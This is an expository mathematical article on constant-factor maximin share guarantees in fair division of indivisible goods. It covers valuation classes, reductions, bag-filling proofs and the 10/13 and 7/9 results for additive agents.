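# Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Any Number of Agents

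## The maximin share and what a constant-factor guarantee means

Fair division is the study of how to split resources among people who value them differently. The resources here are indivisible goods, such as houses, paintings or seats in a course, which cannot be split between people. There are n people, called agents, with equal claims on a finite set M of m goods. A bundle is any set of these goods, possibly empty. An allocation gives each agent i a bundle Aᵢ so that no good goes to two agents. Agent i's valuation vᵢ assigns a non-negative number to every bundle. The empty bundle is worth 0, and adding goods to a bundle never lowers its value. This last condition, called monotonicity, means that leftover goods can go to any agent without making anyone's bundle worth less.

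For a divisible resource such as a cake, the classical standard is proportionality, under which each agent receives at least 1/n of what the whole is worth to her, so vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n. With indivisible goods, this standard cannot always be met. Ezra and Garbuz (2026), in *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations*, give the simplest case, which has two agents and a single valuable item. One agent gets nothing, even if the two have identical tastes. As Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang (2018) point out in *Fair Enough*, this means that no positive fraction of the proportional share can be guaranteed either. A benchmark that allocations can hope to approximate has to drop to zero when there are too few goods to go round.

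### Cutting into n bundles

Two people who share a cake can use cut-and-choose: one cuts the cake into two pieces and the other picks first. The cutter protects herself by making the worse piece as good as possible. The maximin share carries this over to n agents and indivisible goods. An agent divides all the goods into n bundles, everyone else picks before her, and she expects to be left with the bundle she likes least. Her maximin share (MMS) is the most she can secure in this way:

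MMSᵢ = max { min { vᵢ(P₁), …, vᵢ(Pₙ) } : (P₁, …, Pₙ) is a partition of M }

The inner minimum is the value of the worst bundle in a given partition, and the outer maximum runs over all partitions. An MMS partition attains this maximum, and its n parts are the agent's MMS bundles. The formula depends only on the agent's own valuation, the set of goods and the number n. An α-MMS allocation gives every agent i a bundle worth at least α·MMSᵢ, and an MMS allocation is the case α = 1.

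Suppose there are three agents and six goods, a to f, and the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | Total | Proportional share | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 33 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 48 | 16 | 7 |
| Agent 2 | 30 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 42 | 14 | 6 |
| Agent 3 | 35 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 51 | 17 | 8 |

However agent 1 divides the goods, two of her three bundles lack good a. Together those two are worth at most 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15, and all values are whole numbers, so the worse one is worth at most 7. The partition {a}, {b, e}, {c, d, f} gives her bundles worth 33, 7 and 8, so her maximin share is exactly 7. By the same reasoning, agent 2's maximin share is 12/2 = 6, achieved by {a}, {b, c}, {d, e, f}, and agent 3's is 16/2 = 8, achieved by {a}, {b, c, e}, {d, f}.

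No allocation in this example is proportional, because only one agent can have good a, and each agent values the other five goods together at less than her proportional share (15 against 16, 12 against 14, 16 against 17). An MMS allocation does exist, in which agent 1 takes a, agent 2 takes {b, c, d}, worth 9 to her, and agent 3 takes {e, f}, worth 11. But dividing the goods along one agent's MMS partition can leave another agent with far less than her maximin share. If we use agent 2's partition and give {a} to agent 1 and {d, e, f} to agent 2, agent 3 gets {b, c}. She values this bundle at 2, a quarter of her maximin share, so the allocation is only 1/4-MMS.

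When valuations are additive, an agent's maximin share never exceeds the proportional share, vᵢ(M)/n. The values of the n bundles in any partition sum to vᵢ(M), so the least valuable bundle is worth at most the average. Amanatidis, Markakis and colleagues (2018), in *Approximation Algorithms for Computing Maximin Share Allocations*, start their algorithms from this inequality because it lets them replace the maximin share, which is hard to compute, with a bound that takes a single division.

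### Where the share comes from

The economist Eric Budish introduced the maximin share in a 2011 paper on assigning course seats to students. The definition already appears in the job-market version, *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish, 2008). It replaces the fair share used in cake-cutting, which has no meaning for indivisible objects because a student cannot take one n-th of a seat. Budish interprets the maximin share in two ways: as divide-and-choose against adversaries, as above, and as a choice behind a "thin veil of ignorance", a phrase he takes from Hervé Moulin, where an agent knows the goods and her own tastes but not those of others. Kurokawa and colleagues trace the underlying concepts to Moulin's 1990 work.

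Budish's example has two students and four objects: a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock. Each student may hold two. The first student values the objects at 70, 25, 3 and 2, and the second at 52, 40, 5 and 3. As divider, each student does best by pairing the big diamond with the ugly rock. The worse bundle is then the small diamond and the pretty rock, so the maximin share is 28 for the first student and 45 for the second. If one student picks both her objects before the other picks any, she takes both diamonds. The other gets the rocks, which are worth only 5 to the first student or 8 to the second. The shortfall from the maximin share measures how unfair it is to let students choose all their objects in turn. The maximin share is still a modest standard. When two agents divide one diamond and one rock, the agent who gets the rock receives her full share.

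Budish's mechanism guarantees each student at least the share she would have if there were one more student, rather than a fraction of her actual share. It may need a few more seats in some courses than the school had planned. A business school can add chairs to a classroom, but heirs dividing an estate have a fixed set of goods.

### The question and its quantifiers

With two agents and additive values, full shares are always possible. Agent 1 divides the goods along an MMS partition, and agent 2 takes the half she prefers. Agent 1 gets her share whichever half remains. Agent 2 gets at least v₂(M)/2, which is at least her share by the averaging inequality. Agents with identical valuations also pose no problem for any n, because one MMS partition serves them all. From three agents on, Kurokawa and colleagues built additive instances in which no allocation gives everyone her full share. They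 therefore asked for a fraction of it, and this is the constant-factor question for a given class of valuations:

Is there a number α > 0 such that, for every number of agents n, every finite set of goods M and all valuations v₁, …, vₙ from the class, some allocation gives each agent i at least α·MMSᵢ?

A constant-factor guarantee requires a single α that works for any number of agents and goods, although the allocation may depend on the particular instance. A factor of 1/log n does not qualify, because it drops below any fixed positive α once n is large enough. Kurokawa and colleagues proved that an allocation always exists that gives each additive agent at least a fraction γₙ = 2k/(3k − 1) of their maximin share, where k is the largest odd number not above n. This fraction is 3/4 for three or four agents and 5/7 for five or six, and it keeps falling as n grows but stays above 2/3. Additive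 valuations therefore have a constant-factor guarantee with α = 2/3.

The factor can also depend on the number of goods, m. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* (Ghodsi, Haji Aghayi and colleagues, 2017) went beyond additive valuations and obtained a factor of order 1/log m for the widest of the four classes defined below. Even with the number of agents fixed at five, this factor approaches zero as m grows.

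Two quantities keep these matters apart, and Ezra and Garbuz define both. Fix n. For a single instance, let the quality of an allocation be the smallest of the ratios vᵢ(Aᵢ)/MMSᵢ over the agents, and take the best allocation. Then αₙ is the infimum of this best quality over all instances with exactly n agents, any number of goods and positive maximin shares:

αₙ = inf over n-agent instances of [ max over allocations (A₁, …, Aₙ) of minᵢ vᵢ(Aᵢ)/MMSᵢ ]

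The overall constant is α = inf { αₙ : n ≥ 1 }. The constant-factor question is whether α > 0. This is stronger than requiring αₙ > 0 for each n, because a sequence of positive numbers can have infimum zero.

For additive valuations, the two-agent argument gives α₂ = 1. Feige and Grinberg (2026), in *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents*, report the known bounds that α₃ lies between 11/12 and 39/40 and α₄ between 4/5 and 20/21. They then prove that αₙ tends to 1, so for any ρ < 1, every sufficiently large group of additive agents has a ρ-MMS allocation. However, α is still at most 20/21 because it must also cover groups of four. A guarantee of 99 percent of each agent's share therefore holds for all sufficiently large groups of additive agents, but not for every group size.

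For subadditive valuations, the widest class, the open question is whether αₙ stays above a positive constant as n grows. Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2025), in *Maximin Share Guarantees for Few Agents with Subadditive Valuations*, proved that α₂, α₃ and α₄ all equal 1/2. *Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations* (2026) listed the constant-factor question as open in October 2026. It remained open in November, when Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Subadditive Valuations*, proved a factor that is positive for every n but shrinks extremely slowly as n grows. Because this factor is positive for every n, no collection of instances with a bounded number of agents can rule out a constant. A refutation would need a family of instances in which n increases without limit.

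### Four classes of valuations

The answer depends on how agents value combinations of goods. The four classes of valuations considered here all exclude complements in some sense. Complements are goods worth more together than apart, like a left and a right shoe. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002) compared the classes systematically in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, a study of auctions in which people bid on packages. The examples in the table use three goods, and a bundle's value depends only on how many of them it contains.

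| Class | Condition | Value of one, two and three goods |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | v(S) is the sum of the values of the goods in S | 2, 4, 6 |
| Submodular | a good adds no more value to a bundle T than to any smaller bundle S inside T | 2, 3, 3 |
| XOS | v(S) is the largest of a₁(S), …, aₖ(S) for some additive valuations a₁, …, aₖ | 2, 2, 3 |
| Subadditive | v(S ∪ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T) for all bundles S and T | 2, 3, 5 |

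A more natural submodular example, also from Lehmann and colleagues, is a set of broadcasting licenses for overlapping regions, valued by the number of people the regions cover. A new license adds fewer listeners when the owner already covers part of its region. XOS valuations fit an agent who sees her bundle and then picks one of several uses for it, where values are additive within each use. The table's XOS example has four uses. In each of the first three, one particular good is worth 2 and the others are worth 0, and in the fourth, every good is worth 1.

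Each class contains the one before it. An additive valuation is submodular because a good adds the same amount to every bundle. For a submodular valuation v, each ordering of the goods defines an additive valuation that assigns each good the value it adds to the goods before it. If we build up any bundle T in the same order, each new good joins a subset of the goods that precede it in the full ordering, so by submodularity it adds at least its assigned value. The assigned values of the goods in T therefore sum to at most v(T), with equality when the goods in T come first in the ordering. Since every bundle comes first in some ordering, v is the maximum of these additive valuations and is therefore XOS.

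To show that every XOS valuation v is subadditive, let a be the additive valuation that attains the maximum for S ∪ T. Then v(S ∪ T) = a(S ∪ T) ≤ a(S) + a(T) ≤ v(S) + v(T).

The inclusions are strict, as the table's examples show. In the second row the second good adds less than the first, so the valuation is not additive. In the third row the second good adds nothing and the third adds 1, which submodularity forbids. The fourth row is not XOS. If it were, some additive valuation a would give the three goods a total of 5, and the two goods that a values most would be worth at least 10/3 under a, more than the 3 that v allows for a pair. The fourth row also shows why subadditive valuations are harder to handle than their definition suggests. An agent who already holds one of the three goods gains 1 from either of the others but 3 from both. Lehmann and colleagues call such effects hidden complementarities,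 in which goods show complementarity only once the agent owns something.

The inclusions also mean that the best possible α can only fall or stay the same as the class widens. A guarantee for subadditive agents holds for the three smaller classes too, and an instance with additive agents that rules out a given α rules it out for all four classes.

The averaging inequality can fail for these broader classes of valuations. Suppose an agent wants just one good and values every non-empty bundle at 1, which is a submodular valuation. With n goods, her maximin share is 1, since she can put one good in each bundle, but vᵢ(M)/n is only 1/n. The cut-and-choose guarantee for two agents also weakens. When agent 1 cuts the goods into P₁ and P₂, subadditivity still gives v₂(P₁) + v₂(P₂) ≥ v₂(M), so agent 2 can choose a part worth at least half of v₂(M). But we know only that v₂(M) is at least her maximin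 share, so she is guaranteed half of that share, whereas an additive agent would get all of it.

### Supporting prices

XOS valuations have a second description, and most proofs about them rely on it. Take a bundle S. Supporting prices for S are non-negative numbers p(g), one for each good g in S, that satisfy two conditions:

- the prices of all goods in S sum to v(S);
- for every T ⊆ S, the prices of the goods in T sum to at most v(T).

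The prices split the value of the bundle among its goods without overstating the value of any part of it. A valuation is XOS exactly when every bundle has supporting prices. If v is XOS, the additive valuation that attains the maximum at S supplies the prices. Conversely, if every bundle S has supporting prices, we can extend them to an additive valuation w by pricing goods outside S at zero. For any bundle T, w(T) = w(T ∩ S) ≤ v(T ∩ S) ≤ v(T), where the last step follows from monotonicity. So w never exceeds v and agrees with v at S. Taking one such w for each S gives a family of additive valuations whose maximum is v.

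In the XOS example with values 2, 2, 3, the prices 1, 1, 1 support the full set, and the prices 2, 0 support any pair. In the subadditive example with values 2, 3, 5, prices supporting the full set would have to sum to 5, and the prices in each pair could sum to at most 3. Adding the sums for the three pairs counts each price twice, so the total would be 10, but it can be at most 9. Therefore no prices support the full set.

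The same calculation explains the other name of the class, fractionally subadditive. Give each of the three pairs a weight of 1/2. Each good lies in two pairs, so the weighted pairs cover every good exactly once. Fractional subadditivity requires the value of the whole to be at most the weighted sum of the pairs' values, which is 3 × 1/2 × 3 = 4.5. The actual value is 5, so the condition fails. Bangachev and Weinberg (2023), in *q-Partitioning Valuations*, recall that this definition is equivalent to XOS by linear programming duality. They also connect supporting prices to an older result on cost sharing, the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. If v(S) is what a group S must pay for a service, supporting prices divide the bill so that no subgroup would save money by buying the service alone.

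For dividing goods, the practical use of the prices is to limit damage. If someone removes a part T from an agent's bundle S, the remaining goods are worth at least the sum of their prices, which is v(S) minus the prices of the goods in T. The agent loses at most the price of what she gave up:

v(S) − v(S \ T) ≤ sum of p(g) over the goods g in T

Because prices add, this also implies that the losses from several disjoint removals, each measured from the same starting bundle S, sum to at most v(S).

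### The singleton reduction

Many existence proofs begin by allocating any good that is valuable enough to satisfy an agent on its own. This step uses a lemma that requires only monotonicity, so it holds for all four classes. Amanatidis and colleagues prove the lemma for additive agents, and Li and Sun prove it for monotone valuations in general.

Lemma. If n ≥ 2 and we remove an agent i along with a good g given to them, every other agent's maximin share, computed with n − 1 bundles and the goods M \ {g}, is at least as large as before.

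Proof. Let j be one of the other agents and let (P₁, …, Pₙ) be an MMS partition of hers, numbered so that g lies in P₁. Throw g away and distribute the remaining goods of P₁ in any manner among P₂, …, Pₙ. The result is a partition of M \ {g} into n − 1 bundles. Each of them contains one of the old bundles P₂, …, Pₙ, so by monotonicity each is worth at least MMSⱼ to agent j. Her new maximin share is the best she can do over all partitions into n − 1 bundles, and is therefore at least MMSⱼ. ∎

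Suppose the target is an α-MMS allocation and agent i values g at α·MMSᵢ or more. Then agent i can take g and leave. Any α-MMS allocation of the remaining goods to the remaining agents gives each of them at least α times her new share, which is no smaller than her old one. This step can be repeated until no remaining agent values any single good at α times her current share or more, or until one agent is left and takes everything.

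In the six-good example with α = 1/2, agent 3 needs a value of at least 4 and values f at 5, so she can take f and leave. To calculate their maximin shares, the other two agents now each divide goods a to e into two bundles. Agent 1 can split them into {a} and {b, c, d, e}, which is worth 14 to her, so her share rises from 7 to 14. Agent 2's share rises from 6 to 11.

Two routine simplifications go with the reduction. First, we can remove any agent whose maximin share is zero. The empty bundle satisfies her, and removing her cannot lower anyone else's share, since each remaining agent can merge two of her bundles into one. Second, we can scale every remaining share to 1, because multiplying a valuation by a positive constant multiplies the agent's share by the same constant. A proof can then assume that every agent has maximin share 1 and values each single good at less than α, so no agent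 loses much value when one good is taken from her.

Each removal in the reduction leaves an instance with fewer agents, so the reduction works only if the factor available for that smaller instance is at least the original target. A constant factor meets this condition, as does one that falls as n grows, but a result that holds only for large n does not. For example, if the target is 0.99 for a thousand agents with additive valuations, repeated removals could leave four agents, for whom 0.99 is sometimes impossible.

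### Guarantees, impossibility bounds and "hardness"

From here on, a fraction is a guarantee for a class of instances if it has been proved that every instance in the class has an allocation giving each agent at least that fraction of their maximin share. A fraction is an impossibility bound if some instance in the class has no allocation giving every agent more than that fraction. Much of the literature calls these lower and upper bounds, respectively. The true constant α of a class lies between its largest guarantee and its smallest impossibility bound.

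A proof of a guarantee has to cover infinitely many instances, while a single finite instance is enough to prove an impossibility bound. In principle, a computer can verify such an instance by trying every allocation. The additive instance that proves the bound of 20/21 has four agents and eleven goods, so there are 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million, ways to hand out all the goods.

Authors often use "hardness" for such instances, as Ezra and Garbuz do in the heading "Asymptotic Hardness for Goods", to mean that no better allocation exists. Ezra and Garbuz state that they work "without computational restrictions", so even unlimited computing power would not find a better allocation in their instances. Computer scientists also use "hardness" for problems whose solutions exist but take too long to find. Maximin shares have that difficulty too, since Amanatidis and colleagues note that even deciding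 whether one additive agent's share reaches a given number is NP-complete. The constant-factor question is only about whether a suitable allocation exists.

Additive, submodular and XOS valuations all have constant guarantees. The best known are 7/9, 10/27 and 5/16 respectively, and the impossibility bounds are 20/21, 2/3 and 1/2. Whether any constant works for subadditive valuations is open. The best guarantee for them, due to Li and Sun, is of order 1/log* n, where log* n is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or below. The impossibility bound for subadditive valuations is also 1/2.

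## Additive valuations: constant guarantees from 1/2 to 7/9

For additive valuations, a guarantee of 1/2 has a short proof. Amanatidis and colleagues gave a simple algorithm that reaches it. Bag filling also reaches 1/2, and the later improvements build on it. In this method, we put indivisible goods into a bag one at a time until some agent finds the bag good enough. Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations*, compare it to the moving-knife method for cakes, in which a knife moves slowly across the cake until someone calls "stop" and takes the piece.

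### Half of the share by filling bags

Theorem. Every instance with additive valuations has a 1/2-MMS allocation.

Proof. We remove all agents whose share is zero, then apply the singleton reduction with α = 1/2 until it no longer applies. If one agent is left, she takes all the remaining goods. Otherwise, let n be the number of remaining agents, and scale their valuations so that each share is 1. Each agent then values every remaining good at less than 1/2 and, by the averaging inequality, all the remaining goods together at n or more.

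Add goods to an empty bag, in any order, until some agent values the bag at 1/2 or more. She takes it and leaves, and we start a new bag with the goods that remain. Consider an agent j who is still waiting. Just before the last good went in, the bag was worth less than 1/2 to her, or we would have stopped earlier. The last good was also worth less than 1/2 to her, so the bag cost her less than 1. After k bags have gone, with k < n, the remaining goods are worth at least n − k ≥ 1 to her. That is enough to fill another bag, so the process cannot stop before all n agents have one. Leftover goods can go to anyone. ∎

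In the following instance, three agents divide nine goods.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| Agent 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 30 |

Everyone's maximin share is 10. Agent 1, for example, can form {a, b, h}, {c, d, i} and {e, f, g}. The target is 5, and no single good reaches it. If we add goods alphabetically, the first bag is {a, b}, worth 8, 4 and 7 to the three agents. It meets the target for agents 1 and 3, and we give it to agent 1. The next bag, {c, d}, is worth 6 to both remaining agents, and agent 2 takes it. Agent 3 then takes {e, f}, worth 7 to her, and g, h and i are left over. She values the two earlier bags at 7 and 6, both more than the 5 needed to satisfy her.

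### Where the argument loses value

With a general target α, the singleton reduction leaves goods worth up to α. A bag can then be worth almost α before the last good is added and almost 2α afterward. The proof needs the final bag to be worth at most 1, so it works only up to α = 1/2. If the last good were always worth less than 1 − α to everyone, the same proof would work for any α.

Goods worth between 1 − α and α can therefore leave an agent short of the target. Suppose four identical agents divide four goods worth 7 each and twelve goods worth 1 each. Each agent's share is 10, since each bundle can hold one large good and three small ones. The target is 7.5, three quarters of the share. If the large goods go into the bags first, two agents each take a bag worth 14. A third takes eight small goods, and the fourth is left with goods worth 4.

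The proof's second limitation is that it uses the maximin share only through the inequality vᵢ(M) ≥ n, which alone cannot give a constant above 1/2. Suppose there are 2n − 1 identical goods, each worth n/(2n − 1) to every agent. The total is n, but in any allocation some agent receives at most one good, whose value approaches 1/2 as n grows. Each agent's maximin share is also n/(2n − 1), so the example does not rule out better guarantees. A proof of a better constant has to use the agents' MMS partitions as well as the total.

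### Making all agents rank the goods alike

An instance is ordered if all agents rank the goods in the same order. It is enough to prove guarantees for ordered instances. *Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026) credits this reduction to Bouveret and Lemaître and uses it in the form given by Barman and Krishnamurthy.

We sort each agent's values from largest to smallest and treat the r-th number as her value for an abstract good called rank r. Her maximin share stays the same, because it depends only on the list of values. We can convert any allocation of the ranks into an allocation of the real goods by going through the ranks in order from rank 1 and letting the holder of each rank pick her favorite remaining good. At rank r, only r − 1 goods have been taken, so at least one of the holder's r best goods remains, and she gets at least her value for rank r. Because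 valuations are additive, each agent's real bundle is worth at least as much to her as her bundle of ranks.

In the nine-good example, all three agents have the same sorted list of values, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, so one MMS partition of the ranks works for all of them. Agent 1 gets ranks 1, 2 and 8, agent 2 gets ranks 3, 4 and 9, and agent 3 gets ranks 5, 6 and 7. Agent 1 picks a and b, then agent 2 picks e and f, and then agent 3 picks d, h and i. In the last two picks, agent 1 takes c and agent 2 takes g. Each agent ends up with goods they value at 12. In other instances the sorted lists can differ between agents, but the conversion never hurts anyone. Ordered instances are the hardest because all agents compete for the same goods.

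Ordering also makes small goods easy to handle. *Almost-MMS allocations with small agent redundancy* (Feige and Grinberg, 2026) shows this by ranking the goods from best to worst and giving agent i those ranked i, n + i, 2n + i and so on. Each of her goods is worth at least as much to her as each of the next n − 1 goods. This comparison covers all but the first i − 1 goods, so her bundle is worth at least vᵢ(M)/n − vᵢ(g₁), where g₁ is the best good. If no good is worth more than 1/20 of her share, she gets at least 95 percent of it, so the difficulty lies with larger goods.

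### Handing out pairs and triples

The pigeonhole principle extends the singleton reduction to larger sets. In an ordered instance with n ≥ 2 agents, we can give gₙ and gₙ₊₁ to an agent and remove her without lowering anyone else's maximin share.

To see why, we take an MMS partition of another agent j. It has n bundles, so some bundle P contains two of the first n + 1 goods. We swap those two, where necessary, for gₙ and gₙ₊₁, the two least valuable of these n + 1 goods. Any bundle that gives up gₙ or gₙ₊₁ receives a good worth at least as much. We then remove gₙ and gₙ₊₁ and distribute the rest of P among the other n − 1 bundles, each of which is still worth at least j's old share.

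In the same way, some bundle contains three of the first 2n + 1 goods, so an agent can leave with g₂ₙ₋₁, g₂ₙ and g₂ₙ₊₁. Some bundle also contains four of the first 3n + 1 goods, which allows a reduction with the last four of those. We use each rule whenever some agent values the set at α or more. Once the rules no longer apply, every remaining agent has the following bounds, with shares scaled to 1:

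- g₁ is worth less than α.
- gₙ₊₁ is worth less than α/2.
- g₂ₙ₊₁ is worth less than α/3.
- g₃ₙ₊₁ is worth less than α/4.

For example, if gₙ₊₁ were worth α/2 or more, the pair would be worth at least α, since gₙ is at least as valuable.

The first two bounds are enough to guarantee 2/3. Set α = 2/3 and apply the singleton and pair rules until neither applies. Each of the n remaining agents then values every good at less than 2/3 and every good after the first n at less than 1/3. Start the k-th bag with gₖ and add goods ranked after n until a waiting agent values the bag at 2/3 or more, then give it to that agent. Before the last good was added, the bag was worth less than 2/3 to every waiting agent, and the last good adds less than 1/3, so the full bag is worth less than 1 to each of them. Suppose the filling goods run out after k bags have been given away, while agent j is still waiting.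 Those k bags are worth less than k to her in total, and the current bag and the remaining n − k − 1 starting goods are worth less than 2/3 each. She therefore values all the goods together at less than n, which contradicts the averaging inequality.

Procaccia and Wang first obtained a 2/3 guarantee in 2014, and the result became part of the 2018 paper by Kurokawa and colleagues. Later authors simplified the proof. In the four-agent example above, starting each bag with one large good fixes the problem, because adding one small good then brings each bag to 8, above the target of 7.5.

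### Bags that start from pairs, and the barrier at 3/4

At α = 3/4, the triple reduction leaves every good after the first 2n worth less than 1/4, which equals 1 − α, so these goods can safely be used to fill bags. The first 2n goods may be worth more, so they have to start the bags in pairs. The usual choice matches the best with the worst, as in {g₁, g₂ₙ}, {g₂, g₂ₙ₋₁} and so on. But one good in a pair can be worth almost 3/4 and the other almost 3/8, so a bag can start out worth more than 1 to an agent who does not receive it. A proof must then show that lower-valued bags make up for the higher-valued ones.

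Ghodsi and colleagues were the first to reach 3/4 for every n, in 2017. Garg and Taki improved this to 3/4 + 1/(12n) in 2020. According to Heidari and colleagues, they also introduced a new reduction, which gives an agent the best good together with g₂ₙ₊₁. This is safe for every other agent who values the pair at no more than her share:

- If both goods lie in the same MMS bundle of hers, discard that bundle's place in the partition and distribute its other goods.
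- If they lie in two different bundles, merge what is left of the two. The merged bundle is worth at least twice her share minus the value of the pair, which is at least her share.

At α = 3/4, the pair {g₁, g₂ₙ₊₁} is worth less than 3/4 + 1/4 = 1, so the rule never lowers a share. Once the rule no longer applies, the pair is worth less than 3/4. An agent who values the top good highly must then place a low value on each filling good, which reduces the overshoot. Above 3/4, the pair can be worth up to 4α/3, which is more than 1, so the rule can lower the remaining agents' shares. This is one reason progress stalled near 3/4.

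Akrami, Garg and colleagues (2023) simplified the analysis of the Garg–Taki algorithm and improved the guarantee to 3/4 + min(1/36, 3/(16n − 4)). This already gives 7/9 for up to seven agents, but the added term tends to zero as n grows. In 2024, Akrami and Garg proved a guarantee of 3/4 + 3/3836, about 0.7508, the first improvement over 3/4 that does not depend on n. They allowed another harmful reduction, which gives one agent the two best goods {g₁, g₂}, and showed that the loss to the other agents stays small. Their analysis is tight for their algorithm, so a better guarantee required a different algorithm.

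### How Heidari and colleagues reached 10/13

The proof of 10/13 is easier to follow with values scaled so that a share is 39 and the target is 30. Once the singleton and triple rules no longer apply, g₁ is worth less than 30 and g₂ₙ₊₁ less than 10. Together, g₁ and a good ranked 2n + 1 or lower can therefore be worth almost 40 to an agent who does not get them, and the excess over 39 can lower her share.

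Heidari and colleagues choose the last good in each reduction to be as low in the ranking as possible. They give away g₁ and gₓ, where x is the lowest rank at which some agent still accepts the pair. If this lowers the share of a waiting agent, she must value the pair at more than 39. But she rejects g₁ with gₓ₊₁, so she values that pair at less than 30. She therefore values gₓ at over 9 more than gₓ₊₁. Since gₓ is worth less than 10 to her, gₓ₊₁ is worth less than 1. And since g₁ is worth less than 30 to her, gₓ is worth more than 9, so she values no good between 1 and 9.

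This gap partly makes up for the lower share. Once the reduction with four goods no longer applies, g₃ₙ₊₁ is worth less than 7.5 to her, and because of the gap it is then worth less than 1. So bags topped up with goods this small hardly overshoot.

Many such reductions may occur in a row, and a proof has to stop the damage from accumulating. Heidari and colleagues use calibration functions for this. A calibration function rounds down an agent's values in the proof, without affecting the algorithm. One of them works as follows, in units of 1/39:

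| Original value | Calibrated value |
|---|---|
| below 9 | unchanged |
| from 9 to 19 | 1 less, but at least 9 |
| from 19 to 28.5 | 1.5 less, but at least 18 |
| 28.5 and above | 3 less, but at least 27 |

A bundle worth 39 is still worth at least 36 after calibration, so the agent's calibrated share is at least 36. For example, two goods worth 19.5 each become 18 each, and four goods worth 9.75 each become 9 each. A harmful pair consists of a good worth less than 30, which becomes at most 27, and a good worth less than 10, which becomes at most 9. The calibrated pair is worth at most 36, so removing it cannot lower the calibrated share below 36. The true values are at least as large as the calibrated ones, so the agent's real share also stays at 36 or more, however many such pairs are removed.

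The rest of the algorithm adjusts the bags to the agents. After the first round of reductions, with n′ agents left, an agent is green if she values the good ranked 2n′ + 1 at 1 − α or more, and red otherwise. Red agents value every good after the first 2n′ at less than 1 − α, so these goods are safe for filling bags. Some of them are too large for green agents.

If at least n/√2 (about 71 percent) of the original n agents are green, the algorithm performs a second round of reductions and then starts each bag with three goods. Red agents have priority when several agents want the same bag. With fewer green agents, each bag starts with two goods and green agents have priority. The pairs are {g₁, gₙ′₊₁}, {g₂, gₙ′₊₂} and so on, instead of the earlier best-with-worst pairs, so every agent agrees that each bag starts out at least as valuable as the next.

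This seems circular, because an agent's color depends on the goods left after the reductions, but the same priority has to apply to the bundles handed out during them. Heidari and colleagues solve this by making the early recipients provisional. Once the colors are known, they rematch the bundles, giving each one to an agent who values it at the target or more and including as many priority agents as possible. Every bundle that went to a non-priority agent is then worth less than the target to any priority agent still waiting, because otherwise she could have replaced its recipient in the matching.

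### How Huang and Zhou reached 7/9

The best guarantee for all n is 7/9, about 0.778. Huang and Zhou (2025) proved it in *An FPTAS for 7/9-Approximation to Maximin Share Allocations*, whose title refers to a type of fast approximation algorithm. Their algorithm no longer separates the reductions from the bag filling. In a round with k agents left, let u₁, u₂, … be the remaining goods from best to worst. After trying the standard reductions that suit the case, it forms one bundle:

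1. If some agent values {u₁, uₖ₊₁} at 7/9 or more, it pairs u₁ with the lowest-ranked good that still makes a pair acceptable to someone.
2. If no agent does, but someone values {u₁, uₖ₊₁, u₂ₖ₊₁} at 7/9 or more, it forms a triple in a similar way, again with goods as low in the ranking as possible.
3. Otherwise it starts a bag with {u₁, uₖ₊₁, u₂ₖ₊₁} and adds goods from rank 3k + 1 onward until someone values the bag at 7/9.

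Choosing low-ranked partners avoids giving away better goods than necessary. To prove that no agent i is ever left without an acceptable bundle, Huang and Zhou introduce a witness allocation, a division of goods used only in the proof. It starts as agent i's MMS partition, with each bundle worth 1. When k agents remain, it has k bundles, and its r-th best good is worth no more to her than the r-th best real good, for every r. Whenever another agent takes a real bundle, we delete witness goods of the same or better rank, which preserves this inequality, and rearrange the rest into k − 1 bundles.

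Let Δ be the value of the largest witness good worth less than 2/9. The bag-filling stage works if every witness bundle is worth more than 7/9 + Δ. A bag that goes to someone else is worth less than 7/9 to agent i before its last good, and the matching last good in the witness is worth at most Δ, so each bag uses up less than one witness bundle. This is the argument from the 1/2 proof with the threshold lowered from 1 to 7/9 + Δ, so witness bundles can lose some value in earlier rounds.

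A single pair shows how those losses arise. Suppose another agent takes a pair whose counterparts in the witness are worth x and y, with x ≥ y, and lie in different bundles. We delete both and merge what is left, which gives a bundle worth 2 − x − y. If x + y ≤ 1, there is no loss. Suppose x + y > 1. The singleton rule gives x < 7/9, so y > 2/9. The pair rule gives y < 7/18. Because the partner was the lowest-ranked one anybody would accept, agent i rejects the top good with any smaller good, so x + Δ < 7/9. Together these bounds give

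2 − x − y > 29/18 − x > 7/9 + (7/9 − x) > 7/9 + Δ.

The merged bundle may be worth less than 1, but it still meets the lower standard.

The proof is hardest when a bundle that already has a deficit takes part in another exchange. To track the effects, Huang and Zhou sort goods into three classes by size. Pebbles are worth at least 2/9 and always stay whole. Water consists of goods worth less than 4/27, which the proof can divide freely between witness bundles. Ice consists of goods worth at least 4/27 but less than 2/9, which stay whole at first and later become divisible like water.

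The proof then splits according to whether the witness has more than 2k pebbles when the pair stage ends. If it does and there is no ice, for example, careful exchanges keep each bundle's deficit to at most 2/27. Every bundle is then worth at least 25/27 = 7/9 + 4/27. Since Δ < 4/27, the standard holds.

In Huang and Zhou's worked example, three agents divide 17 goods, with a maximin share of 54 and a target of 42. Agent 1 takes a pair that is also worth 55 to agent 2. This leaves agent 2 with two witness bundles, worth 54 and 53. Agent 3 then takes a bag worth 39 to agent 2, which leaves agent 2 with one witness bundle worth 68. Agent 2 finally receives a real bag worth 44 to her.

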